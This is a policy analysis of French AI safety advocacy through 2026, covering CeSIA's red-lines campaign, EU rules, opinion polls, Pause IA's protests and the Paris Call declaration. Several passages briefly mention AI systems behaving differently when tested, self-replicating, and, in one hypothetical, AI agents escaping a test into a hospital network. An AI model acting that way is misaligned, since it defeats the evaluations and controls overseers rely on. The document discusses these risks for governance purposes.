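The UN had already created two bodies that might take up the idea, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* reports that the General Assembly approved both on 26 August 2025, almost a month before the call, so neither resulted from the campaign. The president of the General Assembly formally launched the dialogue on 25 September, three days after Ressa announced the call. Segerie also reports that Bengio drew attention to the call at the Security Council.

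The organisers then held six workshops in five countries within six months. In London, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks to prohibit and what an enforceable prohibition would need: government acceptance, measurable violations and a clear definition. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists representatives of the OECD, UNESCO, national safety institutes and frontier developers among the participants. CeSIA also published an article with Russell on the OECD's policy website. The OECD has therefore taken part in the discussions and given the campaign a platform, but this is well short of a decision by member states.

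The organisers had hoped that states would use the 2026 Delhi summit to endorse a first set of red lines. Segerie convened a workshop there with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. The campaign's list of achievements includes the workshop but no endorsement by the summit, which it would surely have included had there been one. As in Paris, a safety group hosted an event with prominent guests, but governments left the subject out of their commitments.

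According to the campaign, every workshop independently identified the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, because the same organisers ran or promoted the workshops and their own examples already covered most of these areas. The agreement is still useful, since officials from very different countries could have rejected the list and apparently didn't. It would be more convincing if a government with no connection to the campaign had held a workshop and reached the same result.

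By early December 2026 the deadline had almost passed. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had urged states to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His call is encouraging for the campaign, but it implies that no such framework existed and moves the target to late 2027. The Paris Call, signed two weeks earlier, is voluntary, and CeSIA said it was too weak.

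### Vague lines, missing inspectors and absent powers

The most persistent criticism of the call is that its red lines are not points that everyone can see a developer cross. Critics in the AI safety movement pointed out that AI systems already impersonate people and help with surveillance, and that models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, with no obvious moment at which to stop. They also feared that signatories would later discover that they wanted different things.

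The World Economic Forum (2025) had raised a similar problem before the launch. Whether a system has given effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows. A paragraph on handling a toxic substance might be useless to a novice, redundant for a chemist and dangerous in the hands of someone with intermediate knowledge.

The organisers replied that they had deliberately kept the text broad and that diplomats and scientists should negotiate the details. They also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Aviation regulators could have chosen a failure rate ten times higher or lower, but they had to choose one, and aircraft became safer because manufacturers designed to meet it. This is a good answer to the complaint about gradual progress, but it is less convincing about the signatories, because it is much easier to agree that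 a threshold should exist than to agree where to set it.

In its agenda, CeSIA proposes merging companies' existing thresholds, starting with OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on AI that speeds up AI research, but much work remains. OpenAI's critical level included achieving a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks instead of 20. Anthropic's was two years of normal growth in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods, within a single year. Anthropic put normal growth at 35 times a year, so two years' worth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. Because OpenAI measured calendar time and Anthropic measured effective compute, a developer might cross either limit without crossing the other. In March 2026, CeSIA and the American research organisation FAR.AI brought Anthropic, Google DeepMind and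 other developers together to compare such thresholds.

CeSIA also admits that a badly chosen red line could do harm. OpenAI worried about releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but a ban then on slightly better models would now look like a mistake. Another false alarm would make governments less likely to believe the next warning.

Verification is a harder problem. The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. When a reader objected, the organisers said they knew this history and had mentioned verification and enforcement in the call for that reason. They now also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention on their website. That treaty is a better precedent because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, though this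 total covers only weapons that states declared.

AI would be easier to inspect in some ways and harder in others. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is difficult to hide, but someone can then copy the trained model onto a few disks. Inspectors could test whether a model can replicate itself, provided the developer gave them the real model and it didn't behave differently during the test. They could hardly verify from outside that a general had not connected an AI system to a nuclear command centre. CeSIA lists verification among its open research questions, along with whether the international network of AI safety institutes could carry it out.

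The remaining objection is that the countries with the most advanced developers may refuse to join. The organisers reply that middle powers and campaigners produced the 1997 landmine treaty without the largest military powers. That treaty did change what its members do, since they got rid of their own mines, but a country with no frontier developer may have no dangerous AI systems to get rid of. Without the United States and China, the agreement would not cover most of the systems it was meant to control.

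One reason for hope is that in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is one of the campaign's examples. Another is that prominent Chinese scientists and institutes signed the call. But the campaign overstates its case by listing J. D. Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris, and a diplomat who remembers the speech may doubt the rest of the list.

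### A shared laboratory for mid-sized countries

In November 2025 CeSIA backed a proposal that fits the French government's ambitions much better. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls on mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. CeSIA published it with Oxford's AI governance initiative. Its authors include Martinet, Segerie, Bengio and Adrien Abécassis of the Paris Peace Forum, which began as an initiative of Macron's. Researchers from Germany and Sweden also took part.

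The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) argues that a country that can't build its own frontier models, or obtain the chips to train them, will have to choose between dependence and weakness. Few such countries can afford the computing alone, so the paper recommends that they pool their infrastructure, data and talent. If seven countries split the cost of Macron's €50 billion plan for Mistral equally, each would pay about €1.4 billion a year for five years.

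A shared project could help with safety because the governments paying for it could set its rules. They could require testing before each release, let inspectors in and stop a training run without asking shareholders. Several governments would also have to agree before relaxing a safeguard, which offers some protection if one of them panics about its competitors. Countries with a serious laboratory of their own would have more to offer the United States and China in negotiations over red lines.

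But the same project could make the race worse by adding another competitor. If its founders mainly want to catch up, they will feel the same pressure to cut corners as everyone else, which would be especially embarrassing for governments that both regulate AI and own the laboratory. Safety would have to be part of the founding agreement, because slowing down will be very hard once the project has spent billions. The idea is also awkward for Mistral, which could become the project's main contractor or lose its special status.

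The blueprint has one clear advantage for CeSIA, which is that an Élysée adviser tired of hearing about restrictions may be glad to read a safety group's plan for building something. The EFAI laboratory, which followed a year later, resembles the proposal in some respects. But politicians were already talking about a European CERN for AI before the blueprint appeared, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the blueprint influenced the laboratory.

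### What each route costs and can bind

CeSIA had seven staff, so its choice among French, European and international work mattered a lot. An even split would give each area little more than two people.

| Route | What it costs a small group | Whom it can bind | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Comments on three drafts, then years of following the AI Office's work | Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU, through the AI Act | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
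| Technical standards | One or more specialists for several years | Makers of high-risk AI systems, once the law applies | Fines under the AI Act |
| AI Office contract | Staff time, which the EU pays for, and some freedom to criticise the regulator | Nobody directly | Nothing, unless the AI Office acts on the findings |
| Red lines treaty | Seven months for the appeal, then workshops and diplomacy with no clear end | States that ratify it, and companies through national law | Whatever the treaty provides |
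| Shared laboratory | A report and some persuasion, with governments paying billions | The laboratory itself | Its funders can withdraw money or computing |

The EU route looks best on this comparison because the law already exists. It applies to Mistral and to American companies that want European customers. Campos guessed in August 2025 that developers would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026, but warned that the AI Office would proceed gradually and preferred to avoid fines. The guess is optimistic for a young regulator facing some of the world's richest companies. Even partial enforcement would achieve more than any international agreement on frontier AI has.

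EU rules do not stop a developer from keeping a dangerous model out of Europe and releasing it elsewhere, and the AI Act does not cover military uses. A treaty could address both, which is a good reason to keep working on one despite the missed deadline. The call also took few resources for the attention it received. The organisers count about 300 mentions in the media, and the call put a Paris association on a stage at the United Nations, which no consultation response has ever done.

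The two efforts could help each other more than they have so far. CeSIA could try out a red line without a treaty by choosing one narrow example, such as a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It could define that red line with a test and a numerical threshold, then ask the AI Office to treat the threshold as the limit of acceptable risk under Measure 4.1. Companies would object, and some of their objections would improve the definition. Diplomats would then have a limit that had worked in a market of 450 million people, instead of a list of examples.

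## Seeking support from the public and parliament

Ignoring voters is riskier for a minister than ignoring experts, so CeSIA has good reason to show that the public shares its concerns. In spring 2026, it published results from what it called its first detailed opinion poll, conducted by the French polling company OpinionWay.

### The OpinionWay poll

CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that 8 per cent of respondents wanted to accelerate the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. CeSIA contrasted these results with Macron's promise at the Paris summit that France would accelerate.

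When asked what should guide AI above all, 62 per cent of respondents chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21 per cent chose performance and innovation. Seventy-eight per cent worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons, and 75 per cent feared losing control of some systems. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights. Large majorities also supported compulsory independent audits, compulsory incident reporting and stricter legal liability for AI providers.

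The 8 and 42 per cent figures cover only half the respondents. The other half presumably preferred the current pace or a slight slowdown, or had no opinion, but CeSIA's newsletter doesn't give their answers. An opponent could cite the same poll to say that 58 per cent of the French did not ask for a pause or a sharp slowdown.

CeSIA also leaves out the sample size, the dates of the interviews and the wording of the questions. It writes that distrust of the AI race crosses party lines, but gives no figure for any party.

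The sample size determines the margin of error, which is the easiest kind of uncertainty to calculate. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a certain answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).*

If OpinionWay questioned 1,000 people, the margin of error for the 42 per cent is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000), or about 3 points, so the true figure probably lies between 39 and 45 per cent. This is only an approximation, because French pollsters usually fill quotas by sex, age and occupation instead of drawing people at random. The election survey in Public Sénat's *Sondage : Edouard Philippe bondit, l’ex-Premier ministre désormais favori pour 2027* (2026), for example, used such quotas. Still, chance cannot explain the gap between 8 and 42 per cent.

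The choice of questions is a bigger problem. A client can choose the questions and which results to publicise, even if the pollster is honest. Someone who has just answered a question about chemical weapons, for example, may be more willing to support compulsory audits. People can also support audits, liability and incident reports together if nobody tells them the drawbacks. CeSIA's poll is good evidence that many people are uneasy about AI, but weaker evidence for CeSIA's claim that the French government has a "democratic mandate" for international action, because respondents did not have to weigh any trade-offs.

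### What other pollsters found

Google and CeSIA could both find support in a poll that Toluna Harris conducted for Google in May 2025, because respondents were more positive about digital technology than about AI. The pollster asked the French about digital technology and the role of France and the EU in developing it. *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025) reported that respondents generally thought digital technology was good for companies and society. They had more mixed views of AI, and people who did not use it were especially critical.

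The Hauts-de-France region also had an interest in good news about AI, because it was about to hold its own AI summit and festival. It commissioned the pollster Elabe to survey 1,503 people in June 2026. Two-thirds of them used AI, but 54 per cent saw it as a threat, according to Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026). This result supports CeSIA's general finding better than a second poll by a safety group would.

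The most useful comparison is an online poll of 2,094 adults in France, which the British company Public First conducted for the news outlet Politico. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* describes the poll in detail. Of those polled, 62.3 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 12.2 per cent who thought this almost certain.

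| | OpinionWay for CeSIA | Elabe for Hauts-de-France | Public First for Politico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in spring 2026 | 1–2 June 2026 | 13–15 September 2026 |
| Concern | 75% fear losing control of some systems | 54% see AI as a threat | 62.3% see at least a moderate risk to humanity's survival |
| Restraint | 42% would slow AI strongly or pause it | 46% want strong regulation even if it slows innovation | 48.3% would suspend work on the most advanced models |

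In the Public First poll, 48.3 per cent wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models and 33.4 per cent wanted to continue it. The first figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is unclear whether a majority wanted a suspension, but the 15-point lead is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the lead may have been temporary, because Public First asked its questions within a week of the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the development of AI was out of control. CeSIA had published a fairly similar result months earlier, so the resignation probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

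Support for caution was much weaker when Public First presented it as a trade-off. It found that 42.6 per cent would let France fall behind in exchange for safer and more responsible AI, while 40.2 per cent refused to fall behind even if this meant taking risks. With this sample, the 2.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. British and Canadian respondents were clearly more willing to fall behind, at about 53 per cent. In France, 50.3 per cent of men wanted to stay in the race even if this meant some risk, against 31 per cent of women. On this question, the French government is closer to public opinion than CeSIA's headline suggests.

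The party figures support CeSIA's claim of agreement across the spectrum. Among people who intended to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front, 55.8 per cent supported suspending development, compared with 50.6 per cent of those favouring Macron's Ensemble alliance and 48.4 per cent of those favouring the far-right National Rally. The ranking of the parties is less certain than the general agreement, because each party's voters are only part of the sample. If 300 respondents supported a party, the margin of error would be almost 6 points. Smaller groups have wider margins. Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a poll of 1,543 people just before the Paris summit, sorts the French by political outlook into groups as small as 6 per cent of the population. A group that size would have about 93 respondents and a margin of about 10 points.

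### YouTube videos and opinion articles

CeSIA was trying to change public opinion well before it began measuring it. It reasoned that policymakers often take up the concerns of their families and colleagues. By late 2024, CeSIA had advised, collaborated with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had received more than three million views in a month.

CeSIA estimated that this video had reached almost 10 per cent of French YouTube users. If half of France's 68 million people watch YouTube, the video's three million views equal about 9 per cent of them. But this assumes that every view came from a different person living in France, although some people watch a video twice and many French speakers live in Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec. The YouTubers already had cameras and subscribers, and even a third of the estimated audience would be far larger than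 the few dozen students CeSIA's university courses reach at a time.

CeSIA reports the size of the audience, but not whether any viewers changed their minds, took a course or wrote to a deputy afterwards. The OpinionWay poll can't show whether opinions changed, because CeSIA had no earlier poll with the same questions to compare it with. An easy first step would be to ask applicants to the ML4Good bootcamps how they first heard about AI safety. If many of them named a video, CeSIA would know that outreach helps with recruitment, but not whether it helps with policy.

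CeSIA's opinion article on red lines made a specific demand that officials could accept or refuse. It probably reached far fewer people than the videos, which may have made more people worry about AI.

The groups also compete with other critics of AI for public attention. Hiatus, a coalition that published its manifesto shortly before the Paris summit, objects that AI deskills workers, strengthens managers' control over them and accompanies austerity in public services. Hiatus (2025) says French and European policy, including the AI Act, supports a headlong rush into AI. In February 2025, about 750 people attended a counter-summit at a Paris theatre to discuss the environment, translation and work, according to *À Lille, un anti-sommet de l'IA contre une technologie "imposée"* (Bouhadjera, 2026). Translators organised an "anti-summit" in Lille in June 2026 in response to a summit held by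 the Hauts-de-France region.

Some of these critics regard warnings about extinction as part of the industry's marketing. *IA : prêcher l'apocalypse, chercher le profit* (2026), by the small feminist party Parti des femmes, accuses people who preach the apocalypse of seeking profit. In the Public First poll, a quarter of French respondents thought that laboratory employees who warned of extinction were promoting their products. About half thought the employees sincerely believed in the danger.

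The journalist Rémi Noyon is sceptical of predictions of doom but has begun to doubt his own scepticism. *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026) compares the dispute over AI risk with the one over climate change about ten years ago. Critics then accused people who warned of a "hothouse" planet of dramatising the problem instead of asking who would suffer, when, and who would benefit. More gradual accounts of climate damage later prevailed, but sudden tipping points remained possible. The comparison helps French safety groups because it lets people take extreme risks seriously without treating present harms as a distraction.

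### What parliament has done, and what it could do

Parliament's technology assessment office, made up of deputies and senators, adopted a long report on AI in November 2024. Its three rapporteurs, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, came from the National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists. *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle* compared France's strategy with almost twenty others and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the Paris summit. One of the five was to give up an approach concerned exclusively with risks. This recommendation shows that a cross-party parliamentary report can also push governments away from safety, though safety groups could reasonably reply that few people wanted such an exclusive approach.

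The National Assembly discussed AI strategy again three weeks after the summit. Roland Lescure, who later praised Mistral as economy minister, chaired the sitting. Two experts opened the debate, Bernard Benhamou of an institute for digital sovereignty and Jean-Marie Cavada of an institute for digital rights (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2025). The foreign affairs committee also held a hearing on the results of the summit. The Assemblée nationale's minutes introduce the subject with American investment plans, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the €109 billion Macron had announced. Deputies were clearly interested in AI, but mainly in who would own it and pay for it.

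French parliamentarians have considered limits on AI for reasons other than safety. An Assemblée nationale text on AI's carbon footprint proposes restricting deployment where environmental damage would be unavoidable. It also calls for public data on the environmental impact of models and states that no limit would be credible without such data. Safety groups could use the same argument to ask for public test results.

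Authors have been much more specific, asking deputies in April 2026 to schedule a vote on a bill about generative AI and copyright. *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), published by Scam, a society that collects royalties for authors, warned that further delay might kill the bill and that a single amendment would make the final vote impossible. The campaign therefore had a text, a decision for deputies to take and members who knew what they could lose, whereas a call to support "safer AI" gives deputies nothing comparable to vote on.

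When describing its influence in a May 2026 job advertisement, CeSIA cited the EU's Code of Practice but no French law. This is partly because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU and largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems. A French bill that imposed separate safety tests on every frontier model might therefore conflict with European law.

Parliament has more freedom over French public money. Suppose the government asks for €1 billion (an invented figure) towards Mistral's computing capacity. A deputy could propose a budget amendment that releases the money only after Mistral publishes its safety framework. The amendment might fail, since the government has strong powers over the budget, but ministers would have to explain in public why they opposed it. If a safety group had drafted the amendment, the parliamentary record would also be much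 better evidence of the group's influence than another meeting.

An easier way for groups to be heard is through CIANum, the state's advisory council on AI and digital technology. In the winter of 2025–2026, it asked the public what it should work on and promised to base its opinions that year on the answers (CIANum, 2026). Taking part requires almost nothing of a group, but the council only advises, so even a group that fully persuaded it would still depend on others to make the decision.

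### Pause IA takes to the streets

Pause IA wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI until developers can guarantee its safety. It also wants a binding treaty, with independent inspectors to check that countries comply. CeSIA's red lines would also need a treaty and inspectors, but they would let developers continue until a system reached a prohibited capability.

On 14 November 2026, Pause IA and the international movement Stop The AI Race held a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and then to the Trocadéro. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen a few days later. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* reports that the organisers considered the march the first of this size on the subject in France. Volunteers also planned to hand out leaflets at the American consulate in Marseille.

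Clémence Peyrot, Pause IA's executive director, counted about a hundred marchers in Paris. A parallel protest in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was also small, drawing about 150 people according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. But a week later, about a thousand people demonstrated in London for a pause on AI, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

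The Paris march also competed with other protests that day. The authorities expected between 30,000 and 60,000 people on the city's streets, many of them to protest against the cost of living, according to Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026). At most one protester in 300 would have been marching about AI. Trade unions supported the cost-of-living protest, and they can bring members who have marched together many times.

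Pause IA is probably right that its demand is less extreme than many officials assume. But its *La faisabilité d'une pause* overstates public support, at least for France, by citing a figure of nearly 70 per cent. Polls there in 2026 found between 42 and 48 per cent, which would still be enough to support its case. WeMove Europe's petition *L'IA doit être à notre service* (2026) makes a similar demand, asking the EU and its member states to suspend the development of dangerous systems until companies have demonstrated their safety to independent evaluators. The petition also covers data protection and people's livelihoods, so it may attract signatures from people who would not join a march about loss of control.

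A pause is harder to defend against the charge that it would help the leading companies. Mistral rejects the idea and has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Stopping everyone at today's level would leave Mistral behind its American competitors. Pause IA can answer that a race to catch up would make the most dangerous systems more common, and that a treaty would bind the leaders too. This is a reasonable safety argument, but it gives a government that wants a French company at the frontier little reason to support a pause.

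Pause IA has a clear message and is free to offend people because it doesn't need invitations from ministries. Its main risk is that officials will see a small march and conclude that hardly anyone cares. CeSIA's approach suits officials better. In its job advertisement, it compared AI companies with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers in 2005 that financial innovation had not made the world safer, and Lawrence Summers, a former American treasury secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". Banks used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, much as AI developers now choose their own risk limits. Officials can accept this comparison without believing in superintelligence, but Rajan's correct warning about finance is not evidence that the warnings about AI are correct.

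Access could make CeSIA too polite, but so far it has kept some independence. In the newsletter about its poll, it criticised the French government for supporting the Digital Omnibus and doubted that the European Commission would stand up to Washington, even though its director evaluates AI risks for the Commission's AI Office. CeSIA also cited the public's support for a pause or a sharp slowdown without calling for a pause itself. Pause IA could make CeSIA's red lines look moderate by comparison, but it could equally lead an impatient adviser to treat both groups as opponents of AI.

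### Many worried people, few votes

Most people who worry about AI worry more about something else. When Ipsos bva (2026) asked the French in April 2026 to choose the three issues that personally concerned them most, purchasing power came first with 52 per cent, up from 46 per cent a month earlier. This kind of question makes people choose between their concerns, whereas people who tell a pollster that they worry about losing control of AI may also worry about many other things.

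Suppose 75 of every 100 voters fear losing control of AI, but only one would change her vote because of it, while eight would change theirs over fuel prices. A party that wants to win will then talk about fuel prices. Support from voters of all parties can even make the issue less useful in a campaign, because a party gains little by campaigning on something its opponents' voters also want. Such support would make a law easier to pass, but someone would first have to decide to propose one.

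Companies care much more than citizens do about each decision. Mistral knows which duties would cost it money and can explain this to the president directly. A citizen who would benefit slightly from better testing has much less reason to follow the drafting of a standard. Ministers also see people using AI every day and may conclude that the public's fears are not very deep. Because the public's concern is not about specific decisions, a government can respond to it with a general declaration.

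In its newsletter, CeSIA asked for action at the G7. The 2027 presidential election may be a better opportunity, because Macron cannot run again and his possible successors need votes. Debout la France, a small right-wing party, has already published an AI programme calling for a French, sovereign and ethical AI and criticising dependence on American platforms (Debout la France, 2025). A candidate with such views could support safety tests as a form of national control, or oppose them as a burden on French companies.

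Safety groups could ask every candidate whether they would require a developer to pass independent tests before it receives public money for a frontier model. If a candidate said yes, the groups could quote that promise after the election, and any candidate who said no would at least have to give a reason. The groups could then run a new poll asking whether people would still support the tests if they delayed a French model by three months.

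## Judging and strengthening the 2026 Paris Call

AI safety returned to French policy in 2026 more through diplomacy than through parliament. France held the G7 presidency that year, and CeSIA noted in its spring newsletter that the programme for digital ministers included work towards an international consensus on AI safety. By November, Macron had secured the signatures of six governments and ten companies on a declaration. SaferAI also signed it, while CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power.

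### From the G7 to the defence council

CeSIA had high hopes for the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it publicly. CeSIA thought that this might turn even the Trump administration towards regulation and that France could take advantage of the change. But the meeting seems to have been mostly about other things. Digital Watch's *Canada pushes digital innovation agenda at G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2026) describes discussions on speeding up AI adoption and a Franco-Canadian agreement on quantum science. That account focuses on the Canadian minister, so it may leave out what others said about safety.

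The leaders addressed safety more clearly. A week before the Évian summit in June, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, listed "robust coordination on AI safety" among France's G7 priorities, according to Carney. Political leaders and AI executives then began talks at Évian that continued in November, ABC Color reported.

On 20 September, Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reported, Carney stood beside Macron in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a French archipelago off the Canadian coast, and urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI. France presided over the UN Security Council that month. Clubic reported that on 23 September the Council heard Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that frontier models had shown capabilities nobody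 had anticipated.

The appeal that France declined to sign that week was more ambitious than anything it later hosted. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds. Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. France may have wanted to keep the United States involved in its own meeting, or it may have disliked the idea of a new institution.

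In October, Macron devoted a defence council to AI. The president uses these closed meetings to settle matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. Clubic reported that the Élysée now ranked AI with space and nuclear technology as a strategic field, and that the participants were to set French priorities at home and in Europe. The SGDSN, the security secretariat that jointly leads INESIA, prepares these meetings. Discussing AI there therefore gave more weight to the part of the state that deals with threats, although outsiders cannot see what the council decided.

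### What the signatories promised

About fifty people joined Macron's meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video. In the text that the Élysée published that evening, the signatories praise the opportunities of AI, say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and then make commitments in three areas.

The first area is independent evaluation. Governments, developers and researchers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. They will build on the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose newer, longer name refers to measurement and science. They will also publish non-sensitive results in a common public repository, using a standard format that should allow models to be compared. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can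 it do?* considered this an improvement on developers' cryptic warnings about their own products.

The signatories promise better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals.

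The third area is responsibility. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, build mechanisms for shutting them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including in other countries.

The Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out. The table applies five questions to the main promises.

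| To do what | Who is bound | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, developers, researchers | No date | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository | All signatories | No date | Anyone who notices a gap | Bad publicity |
| Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | No date | Outside evaluators, if they have enough access | Bad publicity |
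| Allow independent evaluation | Developers | No date | The evaluators, who will know if a developer turns them away | Bad publicity |
| Build shutdown mechanisms | Developers | No date | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Improve warnings and reports of serious incidents | All signatories | No date | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | No date | Whistleblowers, who will find out whether the channel exists | Bad publicity |
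| Clarify liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers | No date | Parliaments and courts | Nothing specified |

Outsiders could catch some broken promises more easily than others. Anyone could see that a repository was empty, but a weak shutdown mechanism might go unnoticed until someone needed it.

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and get into a hospital's network. The developer promised in Paris to report serious incidents, but it could tell one friendly government in confidence six weeks later and still claim to have kept its word. The EU's Code of Practice is much stricter. A signatory whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must send a first report to the AI Office within five days, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The AI Office can then ask questions, and the Commission can fine a company that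 breaks the underlying law.

The Paris Call therefore adds little on incidents for models on the European market, but it could add more elsewhere. When reporters asked the Canadian AI minister in September whether Canada was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation such as proposed rules for chatbots, according to Karadeglija. A public repository could help Canadian officials learn what a developer has found in its tests.

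### Who signed and who only attended

The fullest list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
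- **Non-profits and research groups:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.
- **Governments that took part without signing:** Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the same signatories. Global News counts Japan among the supporters, probably by mistake, since neither the Canadian list nor Stanciuc includes it. Libnanews reports that after the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries might supervise models differently.

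Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Google's absence is the most damaging for the promised evaluations, because any comparison of frontier models without Google's will be obviously incomplete. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so Macron got fewer of the leading developers to sign than the organisers in Seoul did.

Several of the companies that signed are also far from the frontier. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images. Their signatures are welcome, but there was little concern that an artificial presenter would escape human control. The promises matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI, and for Mistral if it becomes as capable as Macron hopes. ABC Color reported that seven companies were at the meeting, and ten signed, so at least three signed without attending.

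SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, were the closest allies of the French safety movement to sign. AI Safety Connect, which organises safety meetings around international summits, was another natural supporter. Ifri was a more surprising one because it had published the study that accused technology giants of using remote threats as a distraction. An institute need not share every researcher's opinion, but Ifri's signature suggests that concern about frontier models had become respectable in French foreign policy circles.

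CeSIA, unlike SaferAI, is not on the Canadian list, and this difference fits their work. SaferAI specialises in risk management and evaluation, which are central to the declaration, and signing may give it a chance to help write the common framework. CeSIA's stated goal for 2026 and 2027 was to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, so praising another voluntary commitment would have been awkward.

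This could be a useful division of labour, with SaferAI working on the details and CeSIA criticising the result. But SaferAI may become reluctant to embarrass its fellow signatories. It could address this by rating the ten companies on their Paris promises after a year, starting with whether each has published a shutdown plan and named its outside evaluators. SaferAI would then have to report it if Mistral again had nothing to show.

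### The case for a voluntary first step

CeSIA's complaint about enforcement appeared in Stanciuc's report the day after the meeting. She also observed that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits for risk. Each developer can therefore let outsiders evaluate its model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking any of the promises.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration itself, but that nobody would follow it up without regulators. He suggested asking the families in Tumbler Ridge how well voluntary standards work. According to CeSIA's newsletter, seven families had sued OpenAI after a shooting in that Canadian town because the company had not alerted the police despite the gunman's months of suspicious activity on ChatGPT.

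The Seoul commitments are the most relevant precedent, and they support both sides to some extent. Several developers published safety frameworks just before the deadline, which they might not have done without one. Mistral missed it and suffered no penalty. Twenty-one months later, it signed the Paris Call, whose signatories credit the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork but don't mention who broke them. So a voluntary promise can work when it has a deadline and a visible product. The Paris Call could produce something visible, such as the repository, but it sets no deadlines.

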